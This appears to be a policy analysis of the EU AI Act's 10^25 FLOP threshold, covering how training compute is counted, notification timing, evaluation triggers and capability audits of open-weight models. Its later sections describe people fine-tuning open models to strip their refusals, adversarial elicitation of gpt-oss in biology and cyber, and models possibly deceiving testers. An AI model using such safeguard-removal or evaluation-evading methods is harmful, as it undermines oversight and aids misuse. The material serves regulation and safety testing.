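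### Which stages count towards the total

As a general rule, the European Commission wants providers to count all the compute that contributed, or will contribute, to a model's capabilities. Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count because they change the parameters directly. If a developer starts from existing weights, the compute behind those weights counts too. So does the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including data the provider throws away. In the Commission's example, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute used to generate all 100. Since generating a token takes a third as much compute as training on it, generating the 100 samples takes more than three times as much compute as training on the 10.

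The guidelines let providers leave out the compute for:

- synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- evaluations and red teaming
- exploratory research and failed experiments that improve the model only through what the staff learned
- training the teacher models used in distillation, and auxiliary models such as those that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning
- repeating the forward pass to save memory.

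Under the guidelines, Moonshot could leave out the compute it used to train Kimi K3's nine teacher models, but it would have to count the compute those models used to write private training text. A signed chip receipt like those Petrie and Aarne propose would include both, so it could show a higher total than the guidelines require Moonshot to count.

Erben and colleagues proposed a narrower test, which would count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's current state. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on that move took about 10^11, so counting only parameter updates would have left out nearly all the computation. Their test would exclude the computation used to generate a synthetic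 data set that developers could reuse for other models, whereas the Commission includes it if the data are private.

They would also let providers skip detailed tracking of minor operations that together use less than 20 per cent of the total compute. Errors of this size matter close to the threshold, where a provider that tracked 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP could have used up to 10.6 × 10^24 and still be within the allowance. They reason that such errors hardly matter because compute thresholds separate models by orders of magnitude.

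### What a provider knows before training

The Act's two-week deadline for notifying the European Commission starts when a model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. Since providers allocate compute before they start training, the Commission expects them to estimate the cumulative total before pre-training begins. A provider whose estimate reaches the threshold should notify at that point, giving the total to two significant figures and explaining how it made the estimate. A provider with a lower estimate should closely monitor its actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's life, and notify if the model will reach the threshold. It doesn't have to send the Commission its estimate in the meantime.

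It is less obvious when a developer "knows" a model's total training compute. Erben and colleagues identify six points during development at which the developer learns more about it.

| Point in development | Usual timing | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3 to 12 months before training | the most compute it could have, an approximate parameter count |
| Architectural design | 1 to 3 months before | the architecture, the amount of training data, a preliminary plan |
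| Scaling experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | results from trial runs, which make the estimate more reliable |
| Commitment of resources | days to 2 weeks before | the final configuration and the chips set aside for pre-training |
| Start of training | day 0 | the first measurements of actual compute use |
| End of training | usually 2 to 6 months later | the compute actually used |

The study proposes that developers notify the regulator when they commit resources for pre-training. By then a developer can estimate the training compute confidently but has not yet spent most of it. The study is inconsistent about how much warning this gives, since elsewhere it puts the same decision three to four weeks before training. Either timing would allow a test to be prepared before release. A regulator that needed four weeks to assemble experts and equipment, for example, could do so while the model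 was training.

Erben and colleagues don't expect a single notification to be enough, so they recommend a more detailed submission when training ends and another when the provider has finalised the model. They add that some developers may move to continuous training, updating a model without a clear start or finish. Such a developer never commits resources to one particular run, so Erben and colleagues suggest that it give notice when it adopts a training programme that it projects will cross the threshold within a set period.

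Under the two-week limit, the Commission may not learn about a model until after its weights are public. A provider might discover on a Monday that a late round of reinforcement learning had taken its model past 10^25 FLOP, publish the weights on Friday and notify the Commission the following week. This would probably break the law, because the Act requires notification "without delay" and the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply from the moment the model crosses the threshold. But the Commission would be dealing with the breach after the release.

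### Further training by other companies

The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after pre-training begins, including updates after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. For example, two more rounds of training like the one that turned Kimi K2 into K2.5 would take the model past the threshold.

Different rules apply when a company modifies another company's model. In the European Commission's interpretation, the modifying company becomes the provider of the new version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold for such a change is using more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission chose a relative figure because training on the same amount of extra data takes more compute for a larger model.

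This largely removes Microsoft's worry that a small company could become the provider of a systemic-risk model through slight fine-tuning. The Commission says few modifications currently meet the one-third test. However, the extra training for K2.5 used about 97 per cent as much compute as the original K2, so another company that had done the same work would have met the test and become a provider.

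If the original is a systemic-risk model and the modification passes the one-third test, the Commission presumes that the new version is one too, and the modifier must notify. The guidelines have no equivalent passage for an original below the threshold. For an open-weight model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, one-third is 3 × 10^24. A company that adds 4 × 10^24 becomes the provider of the modified model. Because the compute used to train the original counts, the total appears to be 1.3 × 10^25, and the company should notify. A company that adds 2 × 10^24 also produces a model above the threshold, at 1.1 × 10^25, but it doesn't become the provider, because it added less than one-third. The original provider isn't responsible for the addition either, unless the company was acting on its behalf. It seems that nobody has to notify the Commission about this model.

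The same thing can happen with any original model trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, because adding up to a third more compute can take it over the threshold. If the Commission learned that the new version existed, it might close the gap in that case by finding that even a modification of this size had changed the model significantly, or by designating the new version as a systemic-risk model.

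The modifier may not know how much compute went into the original, because an exempt open-source provider doesn't have to publish the figure. If the modifier can't estimate it either, the Commission substitutes a third of a legal threshold. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP for an original in the stricter tier and 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model, so the substitute for the latter is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Under this rule, a company modifying the 9 × 10^24 FLOP model would take on a provider's basic duties after using about a ninetieth of the compute the ordinary test requires. It still could not tell whether the combined compute of the original and the modification was above 10^25 FLOP.

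### Evaluation trigger points

While notification concerns the amount of compute, the EU's code of practice, a voluntary means of showing compliance with the Act, sets a timetable for testing what systemic-risk models can do. The safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires lighter tests at "trigger points" throughout a model's life and, at a minimum, a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market. The provider chooses the trigger points and has to justify them. It can define them by elapsed time, training compute, stage of development, the number of people with access, the compute available when the model runs, or the tools the model can use.

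The code also sets deadlines for the safety framework, the document in which a provider describes its procedures. The provider must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. After release, it must review the framework at least once a year, or sooner if it has reason to think its procedures are no longer adequate. This review covers only the procedures, and a full assessment of the model is separate.

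METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) offers a more specific schedule that a provider could consult. METR, an American organisation that tests advanced models, wrote it as a template for a hypothetical developer, based mainly on the code. The developer would run lighter tests each time effective compute (training compute adjusted for improvements in method) doubled. It would also test after every stage of post-training, before giving the model new tools, letting more teams use it or relying on it for important internal work, and when the model showed new abilities on benchmarks.

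The November 2025 version adds a fixed schedule that is not in the timing section of the version METR dated August. The developer would fully reassess its most capable models on the market every six months, unless a model had not changed since the last report to the AI Office, a more capable one was due within a month, or the model was similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. A developer that had published a model's weights and not changed its own copy might claim the first exception, even if users had trained their copies further.

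METR does not claim that the template would reduce risks to an acceptable level, and it leaves a blank for developers to justify the trigger points. Testing at each doubling of compute is a sensible way to look for new abilities, but it is poorly suited to a fixed legal threshold. If a developer tested at 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the next test would come at 1.6 × 10^25, well past the EU threshold of 10^25. The test after each stage of post-training would be more useful for a model near the threshold.

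Neither schedule binds the provider of such a model. The code's safety chapter applies to models in the stricter tier, and providers of models below that tier can adopt the chapter's commitments voluntarily.

### One model and four checks

In the following example, a check at the end of pre-training would not catch the open-weight model. The provider plans to use 7 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, 1.5 × 10^24 to generate private synthetic data and 0.5 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning. It will keep only a small share of the synthetic data, so the example ignores the compute for training on it. After pre-training, the provider raises the reinforcement learning budget to 2 × 10^24 because of early results. A regulator asks at four points how much compute the provider has used and how much more it plans to use.

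| Check | Used so far (10^24 FLOP) | Still planned (10^24 FLOP) | Expected total (10^24 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources committed for pre-training | 0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| End of pre-training | 7.0 | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| Before reinforcement learning | 8.5 | 2.0 | 10.5 |
| Before release | 10.5 | 0 | 10.5 |

The provider honestly passes the first two checks. At the third, the expected total is above the threshold, so the provider must notify the regulator within two weeks of approving the larger budget. The model will cross the threshold three-quarters of the way through reinforcement learning. If the regulator had asked only about compute already used, the provider would have reported 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP and the model would have passed again.

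The fourth check would also find the problem, but closer to release. If the provider had signed the code and planned to release the model a week later, it would have to postpone the release to meet the two-week deadline for the framework, and it would still have to do the full risk assessment. The third check gives the provider time to do this work while training continues. At that point, it could instead cut reinforcement learning to 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, finish at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP and legally stay out of the stricter tier.

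The result depends heavily on the synthetic data. If the provider made the data public, including the samples it rejected, it could apparently subtract 1.5 × 10^24 under the guidelines and declare 9 × 10^24 for the same model. The total would also be 9 × 10^24 under Erben and colleagues' test if other developers could reuse the data. The regulator would need to settle such questions at the first check, since a disagreement about definitions could otherwise come up days before release. The permitted 30 per cent error in the provider's estimate is larger than any of these differences.

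### Calendar checks and threshold triggers

A regulator could check models at fixed intervals, such as every six months, or whenever a model's compute reached certain percentages of the threshold. For 20 near-threshold models that each spend six months in development and two years on the market, half-yearly checks would total 100, with about one per model before release and four after. Checks at 50, 70 and 90 per cent of the threshold would total at most 60, all before release, and models that stayed below half the threshold would need none.

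The code's safety chapter was drafted on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, according to a statement in *AI Act Documents*. Adding 20 near-threshold models could easily double the number of companies a regulator has to follow.

Most of the money spent on calendar checks would go to open-weight models after release, when a compute check can no longer affect the decision to release them. Calendar checks can also miss a late change. In the example of the four checks, if a month passed between the decision to expand reinforcement learning and the release, a half-yearly check would have a one in six chance of falling in that month. Monthly checks would be reasonably certain to catch the change, but the 20 models would need about 120 checks in total before release.

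Checks triggered by compute already used have a different weakness: they may give a regulator little warning, because large clusters train fast. Ten thousand H100s, together performing 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP a day, would reach the threshold three days after passing 90 per cent of it, or nine days after passing 70 per cent. To give four weeks' warning, the trigger would have to be set at about 4 per cent, when training has barely begun.

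A trigger based on planned compute avoids this problem. The provider would report when the expected total first passed, say, 70 per cent of the threshold, and again before any increase in planned compute. In the example, the provider would report once before pre-training and again before expanding reinforcement learning. The regulator could then concentrate on the second report and on a final check before release.

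But such triggers depend on the provider's own count of its compute. If a provider leaves out a training stage, by mistake or deliberately, its count may never reach the level that requires a report. A calendar check takes place regardless of the count. Calendar checks also suit continuous training, which has no distinct stages, and could pick up further training by other companies after release. A reasonable compromise would be to require a check before release and reports based on planned compute, and to ask a random sample of providers for their records a few times a year. Sampling would cost far less than regularly checking every provider and would give providers a reason to count carefully.

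The laws of the EU, California, New York and Illinois do not require periodic checks of models below their compute thresholds. The Illinois audit is annual but covers only large frontier developers, and the European code's annual review covers only systemic-risk models. The European Commission encourages providers to cooperate informally with the AI Office during training, and its guidelines tell those below the threshold to monitor their own compute. The Commission could use Article 91 of the AI Act to ask a near-threshold provider for its figures at every stage, but the Act never requires it to.

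## Whether training compute picks out the right models to audit

An accurate, timely compute figure helps a regulator only if models trained with more compute are more likely to be dangerous. The evidence for this is good when the differences in compute are large and the training methods are similar. It is much weaker when the differences are small, or when the models were trained in different years or in different ways.

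### Compute as a first filter

The case for compute rests on scaling laws, regularities that researchers found by training many models of different sizes. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text, and it falls steadily as pre-training compute rises. A simple scaling law has the form

L = E + k × C^(−b)

where L is the loss, C is the compute, E is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and k and b are constants fitted to the data. Erben and colleagues reproduce Epoch AI's data on 231 language models, which show larger training runs reaching lower losses. A model with a lower loss also tends to do better on average across many tasks.

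The same law implies that loss does not drop suddenly at a legal threshold. If b is 0.05, a tenfold increase in compute cuts the removable part of the loss by about 11 per cent, while an increase from 9 × 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP cuts it by about half a per cent. If the EU is right to require an evaluation of a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, a model trained in the same way with 9 × 10^24 FLOP probably deserves one too. But a regulator has little more reason to worry about the 9 × 10^24 FLOP model than about one trained with 7 × 10^24 FLOP.

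A safety auditor also cares more about dangerous abilities than about average performance. These abilities are often specific, such as finding flaws in software, and Erben and colleagues say that compute predicts results aggregated over many tasks but is unreliable for any single task. Two models with the same compute can therefore differ a good deal in the abilities the auditor is checking for.

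Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept this. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They still want regulators to use it as an initial filter, partly because a developer can hardly evade it without making the model worse. In their scheme, a developer whose model crosses the threshold should have to give the regulator information and study the model's risks. Capability tests would then determine which safeguards the model needs, and the developer could drop precautions that proved unnecessary.

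Other measures that are as easy to obtain look worse than training compute. Microsoft, which would prefer capability tests, argues in *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* that the amount of training data is a far less reliable guide to capability than compute, because the quality of the data matters more than the volume. It considers the amount of money invested even less directly related to capability.

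Erben and colleagues target the 10 to 20 most advanced models. This is a relative standard, and compute suits it well. Developers have usually used efficiency gains to train bigger models, so the most advanced models have tended to be the largest. The training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. If the world's largest training run used 10^25 FLOP and compute grew fourfold a year, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would have a sixteenth of the compute of the largest run two years later. By this standard, a model just below 10^25 FLOP in 2026 is an unlikely candidate for an audit.

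### The falling compute cost of an ability

A fixed compute threshold becomes less reliable over time if the regulator is looking for models with a particular dangerous ability. Better architectures, data and training methods reduce the compute that a given ability requires, an improvement known as algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency improves threefold a year, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP takes 3.3 × 10^24 after one year and 1.1 × 10^24 after two.

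The same arithmetic gives the delay between an ability first appearing in a very large model and becoming possible below the European threshold. If the ability first needs C FLOP of training compute, the threshold is T FLOP, and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the delay is ln(C/T) / ln(g) years. The last column of the table shows this delay for an ability that first appears at 10^26 FLOP.

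| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute after one year for what took 10^25 | After two years | Years for an ability to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5.0 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 3.3 |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.1 |
| 5 times | 2.0 × 10^24 | 4.0 × 10^23 | 1.4 |

Nobody knows the rate well, because measuring it properly means training large models with and without each improvement. Erben and colleagues call this prohibitively expensive at the scale of the most advanced models and ask whether regulators could fund such experiments. They also warn that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly, so a smooth yearly rate may poorly predict progress in any particular year.

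According to Moonshot's Kimi K3 launch post, the 2.5-fold gain in efficiency over Kimi K2 came from changes to the architecture and better training and data recipes. The two models came out about a year apart, so this would be close to the threefold rate. If K3's pre-training took 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, as Moonshot's earlier token counts suggest, K2's methods would have needed about 4.8 × 10^25 for the same result. However, the 2.5-fold figure is Moonshot's claim about its own product, and the post does not give the measurements behind it. The gain from one company's successful release also does not show how fast the rest of the field is improving.

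Two older open-weight models had similar benchmark scores but fell on opposite sides of the European compute threshold because one was trained more efficiently. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold. DeepSeek released V3 five months later, after training its 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. Both models scored between 88 and 89 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, although V3 had used less than a tenth of the compute. V3 was more efficient partly because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which Llama is not.

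DeepSeek then built R1 on V3's base model. If post-training took a fifth of R1's total training compute, as Erben and colleagues report, R1 used about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP. A later version of R1 outscored Claude Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Anthropic does not publish Opus 4's training compute, so it is uncertain which side of the threshold Opus 4 falls on. Neither comparison shows that the two models were equally dangerous. But if scores like these are the reason to audit the larger model, they are also a reason to audit the smaller one.

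A fixed compute threshold therefore corresponds to more capable models each year. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) described the European threshold as based on technology from two and a half years earlier. If training efficiency tripled each year over that period, 10^25 FLOP in 2026 would achieve what took 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP at the start. A model near the threshold may now be far behind the best models but still more capable than any the EU's legislators had in mind when they chose the number.

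### Ability that adds little to the count

Much of a model's ability can come from work that adds little to its training compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. In the ordinary cases they knew of, fine-tuning took at most about 14 per cent as much compute as pre-training. A model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP would perform like an unenhanced model at the European threshold if enhancements gave a fivefold gain, and 5 × 10^23 FLOP would be enough with a twentyfold gain.

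Heim and Koessler concluded that regulators should count only pre-training, partly because the later stages were small. DeepSeek's spending on R1 has since weakened that reason, and Heim later co-wrote the study with Erben, which counts later stages that update the model. Counting these stages corrects the compute total, but a stage's compute still doesn't match its effect on capability. Erben and colleagues calculate that one round of preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP for Tülu 405B. This was roughly an eighty-thousandth of the compute behind the model, yet it raised the average score across a set of tests from 58.2 to 61.2.

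The effect can be larger on a single skill. Models once needed around 34 billion parameters to answer 80 per cent of the questions correctly on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems. According to research that Erben and colleagues cite, fine-tuning on good synthetic data raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45 to 68 per cent, using about 2 per cent of its original training compute. A model with 125 million parameters reached 63 per cent. These small models were still less flexible across subjects than larger ones, but that is less reassuring if the skill they gain is a dangerous one.

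Distillation also weakens the link between training compute and ability. Suppose a company spends 5 × 10^25 FLOP training a teacher model, then uses its outputs to train a student with 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Because the Commission's guidelines don't count the teacher's own training, the student could fall well below the European threshold even though its abilities came from a model far above it. Microsoft has asked the Commission to stop counting the generation of synthetic data too, arguing that developers cannot isolate the compute behind the portion they use. That would make compute easier to count but weaken its link to ability further.

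Adding all of the teacher's training compute to the student's would not solve the problem, because one teacher can help train dozens of students of very different quality. Erben and colleagues know of no reliable way to convert an improvement from another model into a share of that model's compute.

A model's capabilities can also depend on how much computation it uses to answer. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps, and they often do better on hard problems when they write more. A model with 50 billion active parameters uses about 10^14 FLOP to write 1,000 tokens and 10^16 to write 100,000, though its training compute is the same in both cases. The provider of a closed model can limit this computation, but anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can decide how long it works on a problem, or run many copies and select the best answer.

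Training compute can also overstate a model's capabilities. Developers sometimes merge two models by combining their parameters. The compute used to train both may count towards the merged model's total, but its capabilities rarely increase in proportion. Two models trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each could produce one that exceeds the threshold without being much better than either. Erben and colleagues worry that counting rules might discourage useful research on merging.

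Some model designs make it unclear how to count training compute. BitNet, an experimental type of model, stores parameters very compactly and replaces most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the usual factor of 6 in the compute formula could fall to 0.16 for such a model, which would reduce a count of 10^25 FLOP to 2.7 × 10^23. However, they derive this factor from the energy saved, not from a count of operations. An addition uses less energy than a multiplication but is still one operation, so a rule based on their factor would let a powerful model drop out of the stricter tier because its training used less energy.

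### How far open models trail closed ones

If open-weight models always lagged well behind closed ones, regulators could learn about a dangerous ability from the leading closed models and prepare before anyone could download a model that had it. The gap, and therefore the length of that warning, varies by ability, as Kimi K3 shows. In its launch post, Moonshot ranks K3 behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but ahead of the other models it tested, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Moonshot also acknowledges that K3's user experience is noticeably worse than that of the two leaders.

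On one specialised task, K3 had apparently closed the gap. Moonshot gave each model up to 24 hours to speed up kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on AI chips. K3 performed about as well as Fable 5 and substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol. A regulator who relied on the overall ranking would have expected K3 to trail both.

Moonshot made these comparisons itself, under varying conditions. It ran different models with different supporting software, and a third party tested Fable 5 on the kernel task. Safeguards on the closed models also affected some results. Fable 5 hit "fallbacks", in which another model apparently takes over, on 35 per cent of the tasks in one long software test, and Moonshot says this may have lowered Fable 5's score. GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity guard intervened on 10 per cent of the tasks in Moonshot's in-house coding test.

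Such interventions make the gap in underlying ability look smaller than it is. However, the closed model's low score is realistic for someone planning misuse, because its safeguards stay in place, while an attacker can train away an open model's safeguards. An open model could therefore be less capable and still be more useful to an attacker.

Anyone using the lag as a warning period would have to measure it separately for each dangerous ability and subtract the time needed to organise an audit. The table's two-year delay for the compute an ability requires to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP assumes steady progress in training methods. A developer that distils the leading model may not have to wait for that progress.

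### Raising the threshold or lowering it

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP, mainly out of concern for the regulator's workload. They projected how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their estimates ranged from 25 to 2,007. Even the lowest estimate is above the 10 to 20 models they want the AI Office to focus on.

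Most of the open-weight models now in doubt would fall below a higher threshold. Kimi K3, which probably used 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training, would go from above the current threshold to less than a fifth of the new one.

Whether this is an improvement depends on what the threshold is for. Suppose it starts at 10^25 FLOP, the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, and training efficiency improves threefold a year. After two years, a threshold that kept pace with the largest models would have risen to 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, while one that kept catching models of the same ability would have fallen to 1.1 × 10^24. These differ by a factor of 144, so a single threshold can't serve both purposes. Raising the threshold saves the regulator time by excluding the very models that achieve a lot with little compute. Lowering it to catch them also brings in many older, weaker models trained with the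 same amount of compute.

Erben and colleagues choose the rising threshold. They expect abilities to spread to models trained with less compute, but they would deal with this through other parts of the law and lower the threshold only as a last resort. That is sensible for closed models, which a regulator can still restrict after release, but riskier for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the weights once they are released.

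Regular revision would keep the threshold up to date, whether it needed to rise or fall. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing it twice a year, based on how many models it captures, how much recent models have improved and what is known about efficiency. They note that a threshold meant to last six months has to allow for a doubling of training compute in that time. Because training takes two to six months, they also suggest that regulators publish a projected range in advance, so that developers are not surprised by a rule change during a run.

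They also consider an automatic rule that sets the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. If the largest run were 4 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 4 × 10^25. This rule needs no negotiation, but it would let a leading company change everyone else's obligations by announcing a very large run or concealing one. The threshold would also rise further above the training compute of efficient models every year.

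A second, lower threshold that triggers only a light check would avoid some of these difficulties. It fits Heim and Koessler's view that compute should be used to decide which models to scrutinize, and better measures to decide which safeguards they need. Suppose 200 models a year fall between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. A regulator spends two working days on each, reading a breakdown of its training and running a few screening tests, and sends one in twenty for a full evaluation lasting 60 working days. This takes 1,000 working days, compared with 12,000 for fully evaluating all 200. The saving is worthwhile only if the screening tests pick the right ten models. Small developers would object to any new duty, so the paperwork would have to be short enough for a university laboratory to complete.

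Other proposals combine several measures. Heim and Koessler suggest pairing compute with capability tests to identify the most capable models, and with the number of users to identify the most widely used. Besides the study by Erben and colleagues, the Joint Research Centre has published separate expert studies on identifying high-impact capabilities and on using a model's reach as a criterion for systemic risk. Annex XIII of the AI Act already allows the Commission to consider compute, capabilities and reach when it designates a model.

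Compute, capability and reach are difficult to combine into one test. If a model had to score high on all three, an efficient model would fail on compute, and any unreleased model would fail on reach because it has no users yet. If a high score on any one were enough, the regulator would again have a long list of models to audit. Only compute and capability are usable before an open-weight model is released, so a workable joint test would probably be the light check, in which the regulator screens models above a low compute threshold and uses the results to choose which to audit. The regulator could add reach after release.

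### The Commission's review of the threshold

*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, July 2025) reported that the European Commission would brief member states that September on its plans to update the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher and a chair of the EU's code of practice, was among the experts who supported a revision and a mechanism for providers to rebut the presumption of systemic risk.

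According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission document from early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities for secondary legislation. In April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to a new threshold, even though tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months. The Omnibus that entered into force in July did not change the threshold.

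*EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the same internal document gave lower priority to the criteria for designating systemic-risk models. Erben and colleagues rely on designation to catch the models that a higher threshold would miss. The Commission can already designate a model under the current Annex XIII, but without more detailed criteria it would have to argue each case from a general list, and a provider just below the threshold would have little idea whether its model was likely to be designated. If the Commission raised the threshold before settling those criteria, models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP would lose the automatic presumption with nothing definite to replace it.

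Some critics would rather see the EU check providers' claims than argue about the compute threshold. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify both compute use and evaluation results, because the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. For an efficient model below the threshold, checking evaluation results would matter more than checking compute use.

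## Whether capability audits find what a released model can do

A capability audit, in which someone other than the developer tests what a model can do, could reveal dangers in an efficient model that its training compute would not. But auditing an open-weight model only as published may underestimate what people can do with it after downloading it.

### What an audit of open weights has to measure

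People who run downloaded weights don't have to use the hosted service's filters on harmful requests and answers, and many also remove the model's own refusals. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. They think enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at best make removing them burdensome.

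An auditor should therefore test the model without filters or refusals, and with tools such as a web browser and a terminal to run programs. The auditor also has to train a copy further, as far as a capable user could afford. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who has technical skill and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but who lacks the means to build such a model from scratch. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP. At that price, a million dollars buys 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 16 per cent of the compute behind a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and not far below the share that DeepSeek spent on post-training R1.

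The EU's code of practice asks for much of this from providers of systemic-risk models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the code's standard for elicitation, the effort a tester makes to bring out a model's full ability. Elicitation must match the abilities of likely misusers and minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model. The institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) adds that independent evaluators should get access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. A provider can go without independent evaluators if it has already shown that its model is comparably safe, or if it can't find any after reasonable efforts.

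### The steps of an audit

Suppose an auditor has a few weeks to find out how much an unreleased open-weight model could help with cyberattacks.

1. The auditor specifies the harm and who might cause it. A criminal with little training who attacks small companies needs different help from a government team looking for unknown flaws in a browser.
2. The auditor chooses tasks that require the same skills, at several levels of difficulty. Some should be private, so that the developer can't have trained the model on them. Fixing the list before seeing any results prevents the auditor from picking tasks that favour one conclusion.
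3. The auditor installs the model and repeats one or two tests for which the developer has published scores. A much lower score suggests a mistake in the installation.
4. Elicitation begins. The auditor improves the instructions and tools, allows more attempts and longer reasoning, and trains copies further, repeating the tests after each change.
5. The auditor gives the same tasks to existing open-weight models, leading closed models and, if possible, human specialists, with comparable time and tools.
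6. The auditor reports how the model compares, with a margin for random error and for ability that more elicitation might have brought out.

Comparing a new model with existing open models shows what its release would add. If people can already download a model that does equally well, holding back the new one prevents little harm. Human results help interpret the scores, since 60 per cent could be alarming on a test where specialists average 30 and unremarkable on one where they average 95.

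The margin for missed ability is the hardest part to estimate, and the best clue is how the scores change as the auditor puts more effort into elicitation. Suppose the model solves 30 per cent of the tasks at first, then 36, 38 and 38.5 per cent as the auditor repeatedly doubles the effort. More work would probably add little, and a margin of a few points seems fair. If the scores were 30, 36, 42 and 48 per cent, the auditor stopped too early and should report 48 per cent as a minimum.

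### OpenAI's worst-case test of its own model

OpenAI published the weights of two models, together called gpt-oss, in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked before the release whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to the company's "High" capability level, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. In biology, High means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

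Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained private copies to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They compared the results with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed below High, and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. On four biology tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the trained copy did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1. On OpenAI's own biology tests, it beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. In cybersecurity, it scored below o3, and neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

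OpenAI's internal review body, the Safety Advisory Group, concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either domain. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

For auditors, the difference between the released model and the trained copies is at least as informative as the ranking. On one test of long-form biology questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the trained copy scored above the human expert baseline. An auditor who tested only the released version would have learned nothing about what it knew. In cybersecurity, where the released model never refused, the extra training improved scores so little that chance could explain the difference.

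The study was a developer's test of its own product, though SecureBio took part in some of it. Wallace and colleagues did not train the rival open models in the same way, so they probably underestimated those models and overstated gpt-oss's advance over them. That error favours caution about the release. But they may also have underestimated what gpt-oss can do, because they used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and a determined attacker might do better. They tried several other ways to raise the cyber scores, and none added more than four points, which is reasonable evidence that those methods could not raise the scores much further.

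Their results are also a reason to test a developer's precautions. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology-related data sets before training gpt-oss, but the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full data. Casper and colleagues say other researchers have substantially reduced models' knowledge of biological risks by filtering training data, and they suspect that the details of the filtering matter.

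### Measuring the gap in cyber ability

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has made the most direct measurement of how far open models trail closed ones in hacking. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

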